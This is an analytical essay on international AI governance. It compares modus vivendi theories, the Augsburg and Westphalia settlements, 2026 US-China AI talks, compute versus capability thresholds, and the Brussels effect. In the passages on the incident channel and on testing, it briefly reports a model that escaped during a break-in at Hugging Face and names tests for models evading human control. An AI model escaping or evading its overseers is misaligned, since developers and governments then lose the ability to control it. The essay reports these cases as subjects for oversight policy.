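This is a good reply to Rawls's conclusion, but Rawls anticipated much of it. In his account, Europeans first accepted toleration reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil war. They then noticed its benefits, came to trust each other, and adjusted their doctrines where these conflicted with the peace. He adds that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people you have long cooperated with on fair terms. Horton and Rawls therefore agree that a grudging peace can become a firm one, but disagree about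 whether the parties must come to endorse it as just.

For AI, the time this takes is a bigger problem than the philosophical difference. Rawls describes a change that takes generations. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, and developers release new frontier models several times a year. A sudden change in capabilities could easily come before officials have formed a habit of leaving each other alone.

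Horton also makes modus vivendi look more stable by defining it narrowly. He excludes any peace that rests on serious direct threats, which he regards as oppression. He admits that the boundary is unclear. It is especially unclear between governments, because most treaties depend partly on what each side could do to the other. Threats are central to the long peace between nuclear powers, yet few people would call that peace oppression.

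### Whether consensus is available

David McCabe's *Modus Vivendi Liberalism* (2010) defends the liberal state as an acceptable compromise among citizens who will continue to think it less than ideal. A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its central bargain. Citizens let others live freely and give up using the state to promote their own values, in return for an assurance that nobody will use the state against them. The reviewer calls this a gamble and sees little in it beyond classical liberalism.

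A modus vivendi is a sensible gamble for people who fear losing control of the state more than they hope to gain it. Under a similar bargain between AI regimes, Beijing would stop trying to spread its content rules abroad, and Brussels would stop pressing its own rules on services inside China. Each would give up something it probably couldn't get anyway, so the bargain would be easy to accept but would hardly test either side's willingness to make concessions.

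McCabe's compromise still includes what he calls "minimal moral universalism", a short list of moral requirements that bind everyone. The reviewer complains that he relies on objective values without giving them a theoretical foundation. Governments could do without that foundation when setting a common floor, a short list of safety requirements that rival regimes all accept. If they already agree that no model should help anyone make a nerve agent, they can include that requirement without settling whether moral values are objective.

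Gray and Horton doubt that people will reach an overlapping consensus. Gray points out that most modern societies are far from agreeing on liberal values. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, replies that Rawls meant the consensus as an ideal to strive for, or a yardstick, not a description. That is fair to Rawls, but rivals still need a way to keep the peace before they reach the ideal.

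Even a real overlapping consensus might not last. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* argues that it could not secure the steady moral support Rawls expects from it. Rawls says that it survives shifts in power only if people do not revise the views behind it. Changes in belief could therefore undermine an overlapping consensus, much as shifts in power can undermine a modus vivendi. This matters for AI because a government's new leaders may not share their predecessors' moral reasons for restraint.

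### Augsburg, 1555

The religious settlements of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories, were a long historical test of peace without agreement on values. Like a division between AI regimes, they divided authority by territory among rivals who thought each other dangerously wrong.

The Catholic emperor Charles V defeated the Lutheran princes in 1547, but a revolt five years later undid his victory. Neither side could then expect to win outright. Under the Peace of Augsburg, each prince chose either Catholicism or Lutheranism as the religion of his territory. Lawyers later summed up the rule as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose realm, his religion". Subjects who objected could sell their property and leave. The peace did not cover other faiths, including Calvinism, a newer and fast-growing branch of Protestantism.

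The Empire stayed mostly at peace for 63 years, while France went through decades of religious civil war. That is a long time for a bargain between parties who both failed Rawls's test. But omitting the Calvinists soon caused trouble. In the 1560s the ruler of the Palatinate, one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, adopted Calvinism. This left him and his successors with doubtful legal protection and good reason to want a different settlement. A division that the United States, the European Union and China designed for themselves could create similar discontent if another country became a major producer of frontier models.

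The parties had also failed to agree on what should happen when a ruler changed religion. One clause required a Catholic bishop who governed a territory to give it up if he became Protestant, but the Protestants never accepted this. In the 1580s the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands. He was also an elector, so his success would have given Protestants four of the seven votes for the next emperor. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out. AI regimes could face a similar dispute if a leading developer moved to another jurisdiction with its staff and models, especially if the move shifted the balance between the regimes.

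By the early seventeenth century, the Empire's institutions could no longer settle such quarrels. Religious disputes had crippled its main court, and in 1608 a group of Protestants walked out of the imperial diet, the assembly of princes and cities. Protestants and Catholics formed rival armed leagues. When Protestant nobles rebelled in Bohemia in 1618, they were defending a separate religious settlement, so the revolt did not directly break the Peace of Augsburg. But no institution was still trusted enough to contain the revolt, and it grew into the Thirty Years' War.

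The war soon led to the kind of behaviour we would expect from Rawls's argument. In 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II, who was winning, ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552. He claimed to be enforcing the Peace of Augsburg, according to the Catholic reading of its disputed clauses. A dominant AI power could similarly keep a division in name while insisting on its own interpretation of which models it governed.

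### Westphalia, 1648

The Peace of Westphalia ended the war after millions had died. It limited rulers' authority over religion at home, although it is popularly remembered for giving them full authority there. It fixed public worship and church property as they had stood in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer make his subjects follow him. Calvinists gained legal recognition, and many dissenters gained a right to worship at home. In the diet, Catholics and Protestants would discuss religious questions separately and settle them by agreement, so neither could outvote the other. France and Sweden guaranteed the treaty. The Habsburg emperors, however, kept most of their own lands outside the 1624 rule.

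The new settlement handled conversions much better. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony, where the Reformation had begun, became a Catholic to win the Polish crown, but Saxony stayed Lutheran. Around 1719 a dispute over Protestant rights in the Palatinate brought the Empire close to another religious war, but the parties avoided it through negotiation. The treaty's main religious terms lasted more than a century and a half, until the Empire's final years.

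The Peace of Westphalia supports Horton's view more than Rawls's. The parties did not share religious values in 1648, and the pope condemned the treaty, yet their successors kept its main terms through many changes of ruler and alliance. But the evidence isn't decisive. Neither faith came close to dominating the whole Empire, foreign powers had promised to defend the terms, and enthusiasm for religious war declined. Rawls could reasonably say that the modus vivendi lasted because it was turning into a consensus.

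Governments could copy Westphalia's voting rule more easily than its 1624 rule. The 1624 rule worked partly because churches and monasteries stay where they are. Freezing each AI regime's authority as it stood in 2026 would settle much less, because developers have not yet built the models that will matter in 2030. To copy the voting rule, rival regimes could agree that no majority among them may decide what their bargain means, though they would then have to tolerate deadlock.

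### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that courts often decide cases without agreement on principles. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies legal theory to AI, explains his idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*. Two people can agree on how a judge should decide a case even if their philosophical reasons are incompatible. The decision becomes a fixed point, and judges decide later cases by analogy with it.

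Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply this idea to a split among AI policy researchers. Some worried mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and others about catastrophes from more advanced systems. Stix and Maas argue that such groups should set aside their theoretical disagreement when they are unlikely to settle it soon and the practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support more caution in publishing research that others might misuse, one out of concern about criminals today and the other about future AI systems.

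The proposal suits governments fairly well, though it was not meant for them. Washington, Brussels and Beijing might all want to test whether models help with biological weapons, Washington to protect national security, Brussels to protect its citizens' rights, and Beijing to maintain social stability. They could use the same test without discussing their reasons. What the analyst Matt Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", in which China and the United States each work on safety at home, would require even less agreement.

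Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an earlier success for this kind of agreement. They also describe how scientists who opposed anti-missile defences agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty's later history fits Rawls's argument better. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and when Russia was much weaker.

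Stix and Maas acknowledge other weaknesses. Parties that have not discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends, so a new kind of AI system could expose a disagreement without warning. A quick deal may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Rawls adds a difficulty about evidence, since he thinks an agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to apply them. Governments that adopted the same biological test would still have to decide how hard testers should try to make a model misbehave and what result counts as a failure.

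For Stix and Maas, success means a specific policy that both sides support and officials can carry out, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A joint declaration in favour of "responsible AI" would be the worst outcome, because it would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

### Giving up on convergence

Stix and Maas expect deeper debate to resume at some point. Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors doubt that such debate must ever end in agreement. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy...* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), they criticise what they call the *Axiom of Rational Convergence*, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians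 can replace and still get a consistent geometry.

The main target is research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), warns that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others.

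Leibo and colleagues argue against the axiom by pointing to disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. These disagreements don't refute the axiom, because nobody has observed people in the ideal conditions it describes. But governments don't negotiate in ideal conditions either, so a plan for AI safety that needs China and the EU to agree on ethics first is a bad one whether or not the axiom is true.

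The paper is less convincing when it extends its doubt about agreement from values to facts, on the grounds that societies differ in what they accept as evidence. The paper itself distinguishes disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. A disagreement over whether a model's recipe for a toxin works is of the first kind, so regimes can run joint tests even if they give up on moral convergence.

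In this account, societies hold together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. People may go along with these because they think them legitimate, fear punishment or benefit from them, or out of inertia. Leibo and colleagues want AI governance to work similarly, with several overlapping authorities and with communities able to adapt AI systems to their own norms. The developer of a general model could maintain basic safeguards while others adjusted the rest. This resembles a system of shared minimum rules with local rules added, though dividing the world by jurisdiction would try to reduce the overlap between authorities.

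The analogy with a society has a serious gap, because no court or legislature can bind Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Leibo and colleagues also recognise that governments that agree on a goal such as preventing human extinction would still have to argue over who pays and which costs are acceptable. Some may wait for others to start, or enjoy the added safety without contributing. They treat overwhelming power in the hands of one actor or coalition as the fundamental danger. Their arrangement could therefore survive endless disagreement but not a large enough shift in power, which was Rawls's objection to a modus vivendi.

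Leibo and colleagues would call an arrangement successful if rivals kept resolving their conflicts without violence and were secure enough to cooperate and innovate, even if their values never converged. Suppose the United States and China used the same biological test for ten years, otherwise left each other's rules alone, and quarrelled throughout. Stix and Maas could call the agreement a success once both governments were using the test, while Leibo and colleagues would be more interested in how the two had handled their quarrels. Gray and Horton could also be satisfied, as long as fear was not the only thing keeping the peace. Rawls would ask what happened when one country became strong enough to do without the agreement.

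## The United States and China: separate regimes with a common floor

The United States and China build the most capable AI models and are the least likely to accept each other's rules. In 2026 their governments resumed official talks on AI risk after a gap of more than two years, and analysts disagreed about what the talks were for. Some wanted each country to keep its own regime and get better at safety, while others wanted the two governments to jointly limit their developers. A common floor lies somewhere between these positions.

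### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for the modest option, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". He studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

He starts from the view that the two countries probably can't make a binding agreement with real force now, because each sees AI as critical to a contest for supremacy. Events since he wrote in July mostly support him. By early December the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but neither had publicly accepted any limit on the models its companies may build.

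Sheehan then argues that each government will act on safety whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own national security. This is plausible for quick precautions but less so for slow ones. If a week of testing stops a model from helping a terrorist in Ohio make a pathogen, the United States gains from the test even if China tests nothing. But if making a model safe took six months, and a rival could use those months to pull ahead, a self-interested government might skip the work even though both countries would be better off if both did it.

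Even leading scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so Sheehan thinks it matters far more that both countries improve than that they follow the same rules. American researchers have more experience testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, while Chinese regulators have more experience running a compulsory registration and testing system. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy that system, much of which conflicts with American views on free speech, but he thinks American officials could learn from how it works.

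Sharing tests is risky because working out how to detect a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to create it. Sheehan would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made models 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either percentage, so officials would have to use their judgement, and cautious ones would probably share very little. Sheehan suggests they could discuss general approaches to testing instead.

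Finally, Sheehan expects talks to correct worst-case assumptions, since a government that knows nothing about its rival's safeguards will tend to assume there are none. Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously" may be lying, but a few hours of technical discussion will often show whether they have thought about it. The Americans would gain confidence that the Chinese understand the risk, but not in their intentions. This might not calm a race, because a government could also learn that its rival is further ahead than it thought.

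In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who is based in Beijing, calls for practical cooperation alongside competition, as Sheehan does.

This in effect divides supervision by developer: each government oversees its own companies, and neither makes its precautions depend on the other's. Cheating would not easily break this arrangement, because a government that tests models for its own benefit has no reason to stop when it catches its rival cutting corners. For the same reason, the arrangement gives neither government a way to get the other to do more. Sheehan accepts that it might not be enough, and he would welcome binding agreements as a bonus.

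### Exchange or mutual limits

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to achieve more. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), quotes him as seeking agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The industry analyst Paul Triolo expects less, but thinks the governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft.

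MacCarthy and Schonander reject McGuire's aim and consider Triolo's premature. They want technical experts from the two sides to meet regularly and share what they know about a few risks, with no concessions on either side. Their initial list covers cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Red lines might follow once the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

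MacCarthy and Schonander take as their model a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander read it, each government already thought this policy wise, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

The disagreement with McGuire depends largely on how much countries must sacrifice for safety. If the necessary precautions require little sacrifice, each government will take them alone and a negotiation would only cause delay. If they include holding back a model for six months, each may refuse to act without a promise from the other, which exchanging test methods won't provide. McGuire is probably right that precautions requiring large sacrifices need mutual limits. But he also wants to keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them to preserve America's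 lead, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept limits on its developers on those terms.

### Expertise without authority

Both kinds of talks need officials who understand frontier models and can make decisions about them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on the agencies behind the talks, finds that neither government has combined this expertise with the authority to decide, and calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

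In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but it specializes in cyber operations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with China, but his staff is small and his department has traditionally had little to do with AI.

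To some extent, China has the opposite problem. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but its main concern is online content, and no Chinese agency specialises in judging the dangers of frontier models. The nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The network does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

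The two governments met this difficulty at their first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society considers the American team also too generalist. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries played a supporting role, and that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration.

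Asia Society presents the gap as an obstacle to diplomacy, while granting that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. If the two countries pursue safety in parallel, the gap probably does more harm within each country than to diplomacy. If the most important decisions are domestic, each country needs someone who can recognise a dangerous model and has the power to stop it, whether or not the two governments ever meet.

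### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted some weeks later that Washington had still issued no parallel statement. But Bessent had spoken of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from "nonstate actors", a narrower aim than China's, which was to improve AI governance in general.

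The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the trade consultations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

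After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes in turn. These texts are the best evidence of a real agreement because they match almost word for word. Both establish a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The American text also uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers, where the Chinese text has "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's text suggests otherwise. This is a reason for caution when only one government describes what both have accepted.

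Unlike an exchange of good practice, the incident channel will work only if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found this definition unclear in September. It was still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If an American model escaped in the same way as in the July break-in at Hugging Face and got into a Chinese company's servers, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick warning would be valuable. But Beijing would also learn from the warning that an American developer had lost control of a model, and perhaps how capable the model was.

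Bessent raised expectations for November in a speech on the 10th, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the planned session took place, though the leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November.

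In accounts of their Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi both endorse AI precautions of some kind, but "minimum guardrails" is Trump's description. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language account from China's official news agency, Xinhua, gives Xi's position in more general terms, reporting that he called on both countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control.

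Bessent described the most specific commitment the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first wording clearly covers a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. It is therefore weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which was narrower but which both presidents affirmed.

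Trump also rejected global AI regulation in Shenzhen, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). China's declared position is nearly the opposite. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". The foreign ministry also maintains that the United Nations should be the main channel, with dialogue between China and the United States alongside it, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

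Trump's position leaves more room, at least on paper, for dividing the world into separate regimes, because a government that refuses global rules has little basis for imposing its own rules on China. A common floor of a few rules might still suit both governments. Beijing could present it as a first step towards global rules, and Washington could present it as a list of measures it was taking anyway.

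The AI talks are weakened by their ties to trade negotiations. Sheehan insists that they must not become a bargain in which China offers more safety in exchange for American chips, because officials who treat safety as a concession will do it badly. Yet the first session was part of a trade negotiation, and Bessent runs both sets of talks. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to spend much of their time on tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires in January. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.

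### What a common floor could contain

Some analysts think the major powers already agree on the essentials. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, identifies four dangers that recur in official documents: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. It also finds growing support for testing models before release and reporting serious incidents, and proposes a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, like the one in New York's RAISE Act.

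The article somewhat overstates the agreement. Its evidence includes a draft bill in Congress, a voluntary American scheme, and frameworks from a Shanghai laboratory and an Emirati company, none of which binds a government. Still, the United States and China each have something to build on in most of these areas.

| Possible requirement | Basis in the United States | Basis in China | Main obstacle |
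|---|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Classified nuclear tests of Anthropic's models since 2024; CAISI's voluntary agreements | National standards committee's 2025 safety framework | Detailed tests can help weapon makers |
| Test for cyberattack skills | June 2026 executive order | The same framework | Each country suspects the other of using these skills against it |
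| Test for loss of control | California's SB 53 | The same framework | The science is unsettled |
| Limits on mass manipulation | Little in the main state safety laws | Extensive content rules | No shared idea of what counts as manipulation |
| Report serious incidents | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Rapid-reporting rules | No agreed list of incidents |

Weapons of mass destruction look like the best place to start. Asia Society suggests they may be the most tractable early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain the ability to make them. Cyberattacks are more urgent but more delicate, because the United States accuses China of targeting its critical infrastructure, and officials on both sides would be discussing techniques their own agencies might use. Manipulation should probably be left out. A rule against it would require American officials to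 agree with Chinese censors on which kinds of persuasion are harmful, and the attempt could damage cooperation on everything else.

### The trouble with counting operations

A floor also needs a rule for which models it covers. The usual rule is a *compute threshold*, which covers any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The GCSP article describes a rough consensus near 10^26 operations, citing South Korea's AI law, a tier in the Chinese framework and the draft American bill. The article proposes a band of 10^26 to 10^27, paired with capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art".

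Better algorithms weaken any such band, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less training. The GCSP article accepts that governments would have to review the band as algorithms improve. But a threshold of 10^26 operations fails as soon as one leading developer can build a frontier model with fewer, and a floor with an exception that large would be of little use.

Combining a compute threshold with a capability test doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a model must meet both conditions, one trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is exempt however dangerous it is. If either condition is enough, the capability test still has to identify dangerous models trained with less compute, and the compute threshold adds only large models that may be harmless.

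Governments could lower the threshold instead, but they would have to keep lowering it. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, close to the EU's threshold of 10^25. A threshold that low would by then also cover many models far behind the frontier.

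American export controls leave Chinese developers with much less computing power than their American rivals, so a threshold that only the largest training runs cross could bind American companies more than Chinese ones. Congress would be unlikely to accept that for long.

Compute is still useful as an early warning, because a very large training run is worth a government's attention before anyone knows what the model can do. Officials could require notice of runs above a certain size and base the heavier duties on test results.

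### What a capability threshold would need

A capability threshold covers a model because of what it can do. Officials must set an exact task and a cutoff score in advance. For biological weapons, testers might give volunteers with basic laboratory training a harmless task that requires similar skills. Suppose 10% succeed using a search engine and 30% succeed with the model's help. Officials would need to have already decided whether a rise of 20 percentage points is too much. They would also need to agree on how much expert help the volunteers get in drawing out the model's abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

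The threshold should be absolute. The GCSP article's phrase "well beyond the prior state of the art" sets a relative threshold, so a second model as dangerous as last month's would not count.

Secrecy makes a shared threshold harder to set. Under the American executive order of June 2026, a classified benchmark of cyber skills determines which models the voluntary scheme covers. Publishing the benchmark could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations, according to Asia Society, but Beijing can't adopt a threshold it isn't allowed to see. The two governments could instead publish a description of the ability that worries them and each write its own secret test. To check that the tests were about equally strict, both could run them on the same open-weight model and compare the results. If the model failed the American test but passed the Chinese one, the governments would not yet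 have a common floor.

But access is unequal. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all Chinese models are open, so American officials can download and test them without asking permission. The best American models are closed. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and Triolo calls sharing such models "politically radioactive". Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, but people in Washington easily take this argument for an attempt to obtain the technology. Beijing would therefore have to rely on American test results, while Washington could check many Chinese results itself.

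Tests tied to a model's release would also miss models that developers use only in-house. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and Bessent and the GCSP article also concentrate on testing before release. A floor of this kind would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. To close the gap, both governments would have to require tests during training and before a developer's own staff begin using a model.

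## Competition between regimes for developers and followers

Governments that don't interfere with each other's AI rules may still compete to attract developers or to have other countries adopt their rules. This is called *regime competition*. A developer can move to a country with lighter rules or withhold its products from a strict one, and a country without AI rules can copy another country's. Competition could support a lasting division if it left governments with different rules for people who want different things. But many theorists expect it to weaken rules everywhere, or to spread the strictest large market's rules to every country.

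### Moving to better or worse rules

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the optimistic view in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He imagined families choosing among towns with different taxes and services. Families who care a lot about schools move to a town with high taxes and good schools, while others choose a town with low taxes and fewer services. The families never have to agree on policy, because those who want different policies live in different places.

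Tiebout's model, in which families choose the town whose policies suit them, works only under strong assumptions. Families must be able to move freely among many towns, know what each one offers, and have an income that doesn't depend on where they live. One town's policies must not help or harm another town. AI regulation meets almost none of these conditions. There are only a few large regimes, a frontier developer can't easily move its staff and data centres, and a model built under lax rules can do harm abroad. Tiebout's families also live with the results of their choice, whereas a developer that picks a lax country leaves much of the risk to the public.

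Competition can then become a *race to the bottom*, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. Suppose two countries each host one developer, each developer is worth 5 to its host in taxes and jobs, and compulsory testing prevents harm of 2 per developer. If both countries require testing, each gets 5. If only one drops the requirement, both developers move there, and it gets 10 minus 4, or 6, while the other country gets nothing. If both drop it, each keeps its developer but suffers the harm, and gets 3. Each country does better by dropping the requirement whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 3 instead of 5.

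*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article, compares companies that exploit gaps between rules to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking farther along the coast. This would work against a tax on docking, but not against a tax on sales in the king's markets. Similarly, a French developer that moved to Texas would still have to meet the AI Act's main obligations for any model it sold in France. Rules about what developers do inside their laboratories are easier to escape by moving, because a government can best enforce them where the staff and computers are.

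### How strict rules can spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom, which he called the *California effect*. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers built cars that met those limits because they did not want to lose such a large market, and they then had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Other states adopted California's standards, and Congress later moved the national ones closer to them.

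The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied a similar idea to the EU. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can export its rules without help from other governments or international institutions. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about a later book on the subject, sets out five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
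- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Capital moves much more easily.
- Companies prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere, which Bradford calls *non-divisibility*.

Companies may prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere for several reasons. Splitting a product may be technically difficult or sacrifice economies of scale. Sometimes splitting is legally impossible, as when two global companies want to merge and cannot do so in only some countries. A company may also not want to tell customers in Brazil that it protects them less well than customers in Belgium.

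Bradford distinguishes this *de facto* effect from a *de jure* one, in which other governments copy EU law. Local companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for such laws so that their competitors have to follow the same rules. EU law is also detailed and available in many languages, which makes it easier for a country with a small civil service to copy.

If all five conditions hold, Bradford expects the stricter regulator's standard to prevail, even when two equal powers disagree. AI regimes would then differ in law but not in practice. But it is unclear whether the EU meets the conditions when it regulates AI. Its AI Office is short of staff, and its politicians have become less keen on strict rules.

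It also isn't always clear which rules are "stricter". A car that meets California's exhaust limits also meets looser ones, so a carmaker can sell it anywhere. But no chatbot could answer a question about Tiananmen Square in a way that satisfies both Chinese and European officials. Bradford recognises that technology companies have not applied China's stricter speech rules worldwide, and attributes this to the values behind those rules. The Brussels effect can therefore spread testing requirements much more easily than rules about what a model may say.

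Some critics think the Brussels effect is a kind of interference. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, endorses the charge that the EU coerces other countries through conditions on market access, without giving the people affected a vote. This is a fair complaint about democracy, but a division by market allows a government to set conditions for selling in its own market. It would be different if the EU wrote those conditions in order to change life elsewhere. Bradford says that the spread of EU rules was for a long time mostly an unintended by-product, and that EU institutions later saw that it was useful.

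### One model or several

Divisibility matters most for AI because developers can change some parts of a model's behaviour at very little expense but can barely change others. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) describe a developer that first decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to offer a separate version there or sell one EU-compliant version everywhere. They expected at least some of the EU's AI rules to spread in this way.

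Suppose a developer earns 40 a year outside the EU and 10 inside it, and complying with EU rules costs it 3. If it leaves the EU, it earns 40. If it stays, it must either pay to maintain a separate EU version or sell the EU version to everyone and lose some business elsewhere.

| Cost of a separate version | Loss from selling the EU version everywhere | Profit with two versions | Profit with one version | Best choice |
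|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 46 | 43 | Two versions |
| 6 | 4 | 41 | 43 | EU version everywhere |
| 8 | 9 | 39 | 38 | Leave the EU and earn 40 |

Different rules can coexist easily only in the top row. In the middle row, American users get a product shaped by EU rules, and the US government may resent that. In the bottom row, Europeans lose access to the product.

The row that applies depends largely on the rule. Filters and labels are easy to vary between countries. A chatbot can refuse political questions in one country and answer them in another using the same underlying model. Limits on training data are harder to follow in only one country, because the developer may have to train a second model without the forbidden data. Protection against theft can hardly vary by country, since a thief who can copy a model's parameters in Texas has no need to break into a European data centre. A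 developer that learns from a test that its model can help someone make a pathogen could ignore the result outside Europe, but it would have trouble defending that choice in an American court after an accident.

On this reasoning, safeguards against catastrophe tend to spread to other countries along with the model, while rules about content can apply only in the country that sets them. This suits governments that want common minimum safeguards but disagree about everything else.

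Developers can also separate users by location more easily than by nationality. Anthropic could not separate the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). So when a US order in June 2026 barred foreigners from two of its models, the company withdrew them much more widely. The US, rather than the EU, had in effect accidentally set a rule for other countries.

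Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that the Brussels effect is the right theory for the AI Act. Crum finds the Act mostly procedural and open-ended, and thinks its influence abroad better fits *experimentalist governance*, in which authorities set broad goals, try out methods and revise them as they learn. This kind of influence would leave other regimes more freedom, because a company can adopt a procedure such as risk assessment worldwide and still make different decisions in different markets.

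### A game between governments and developers

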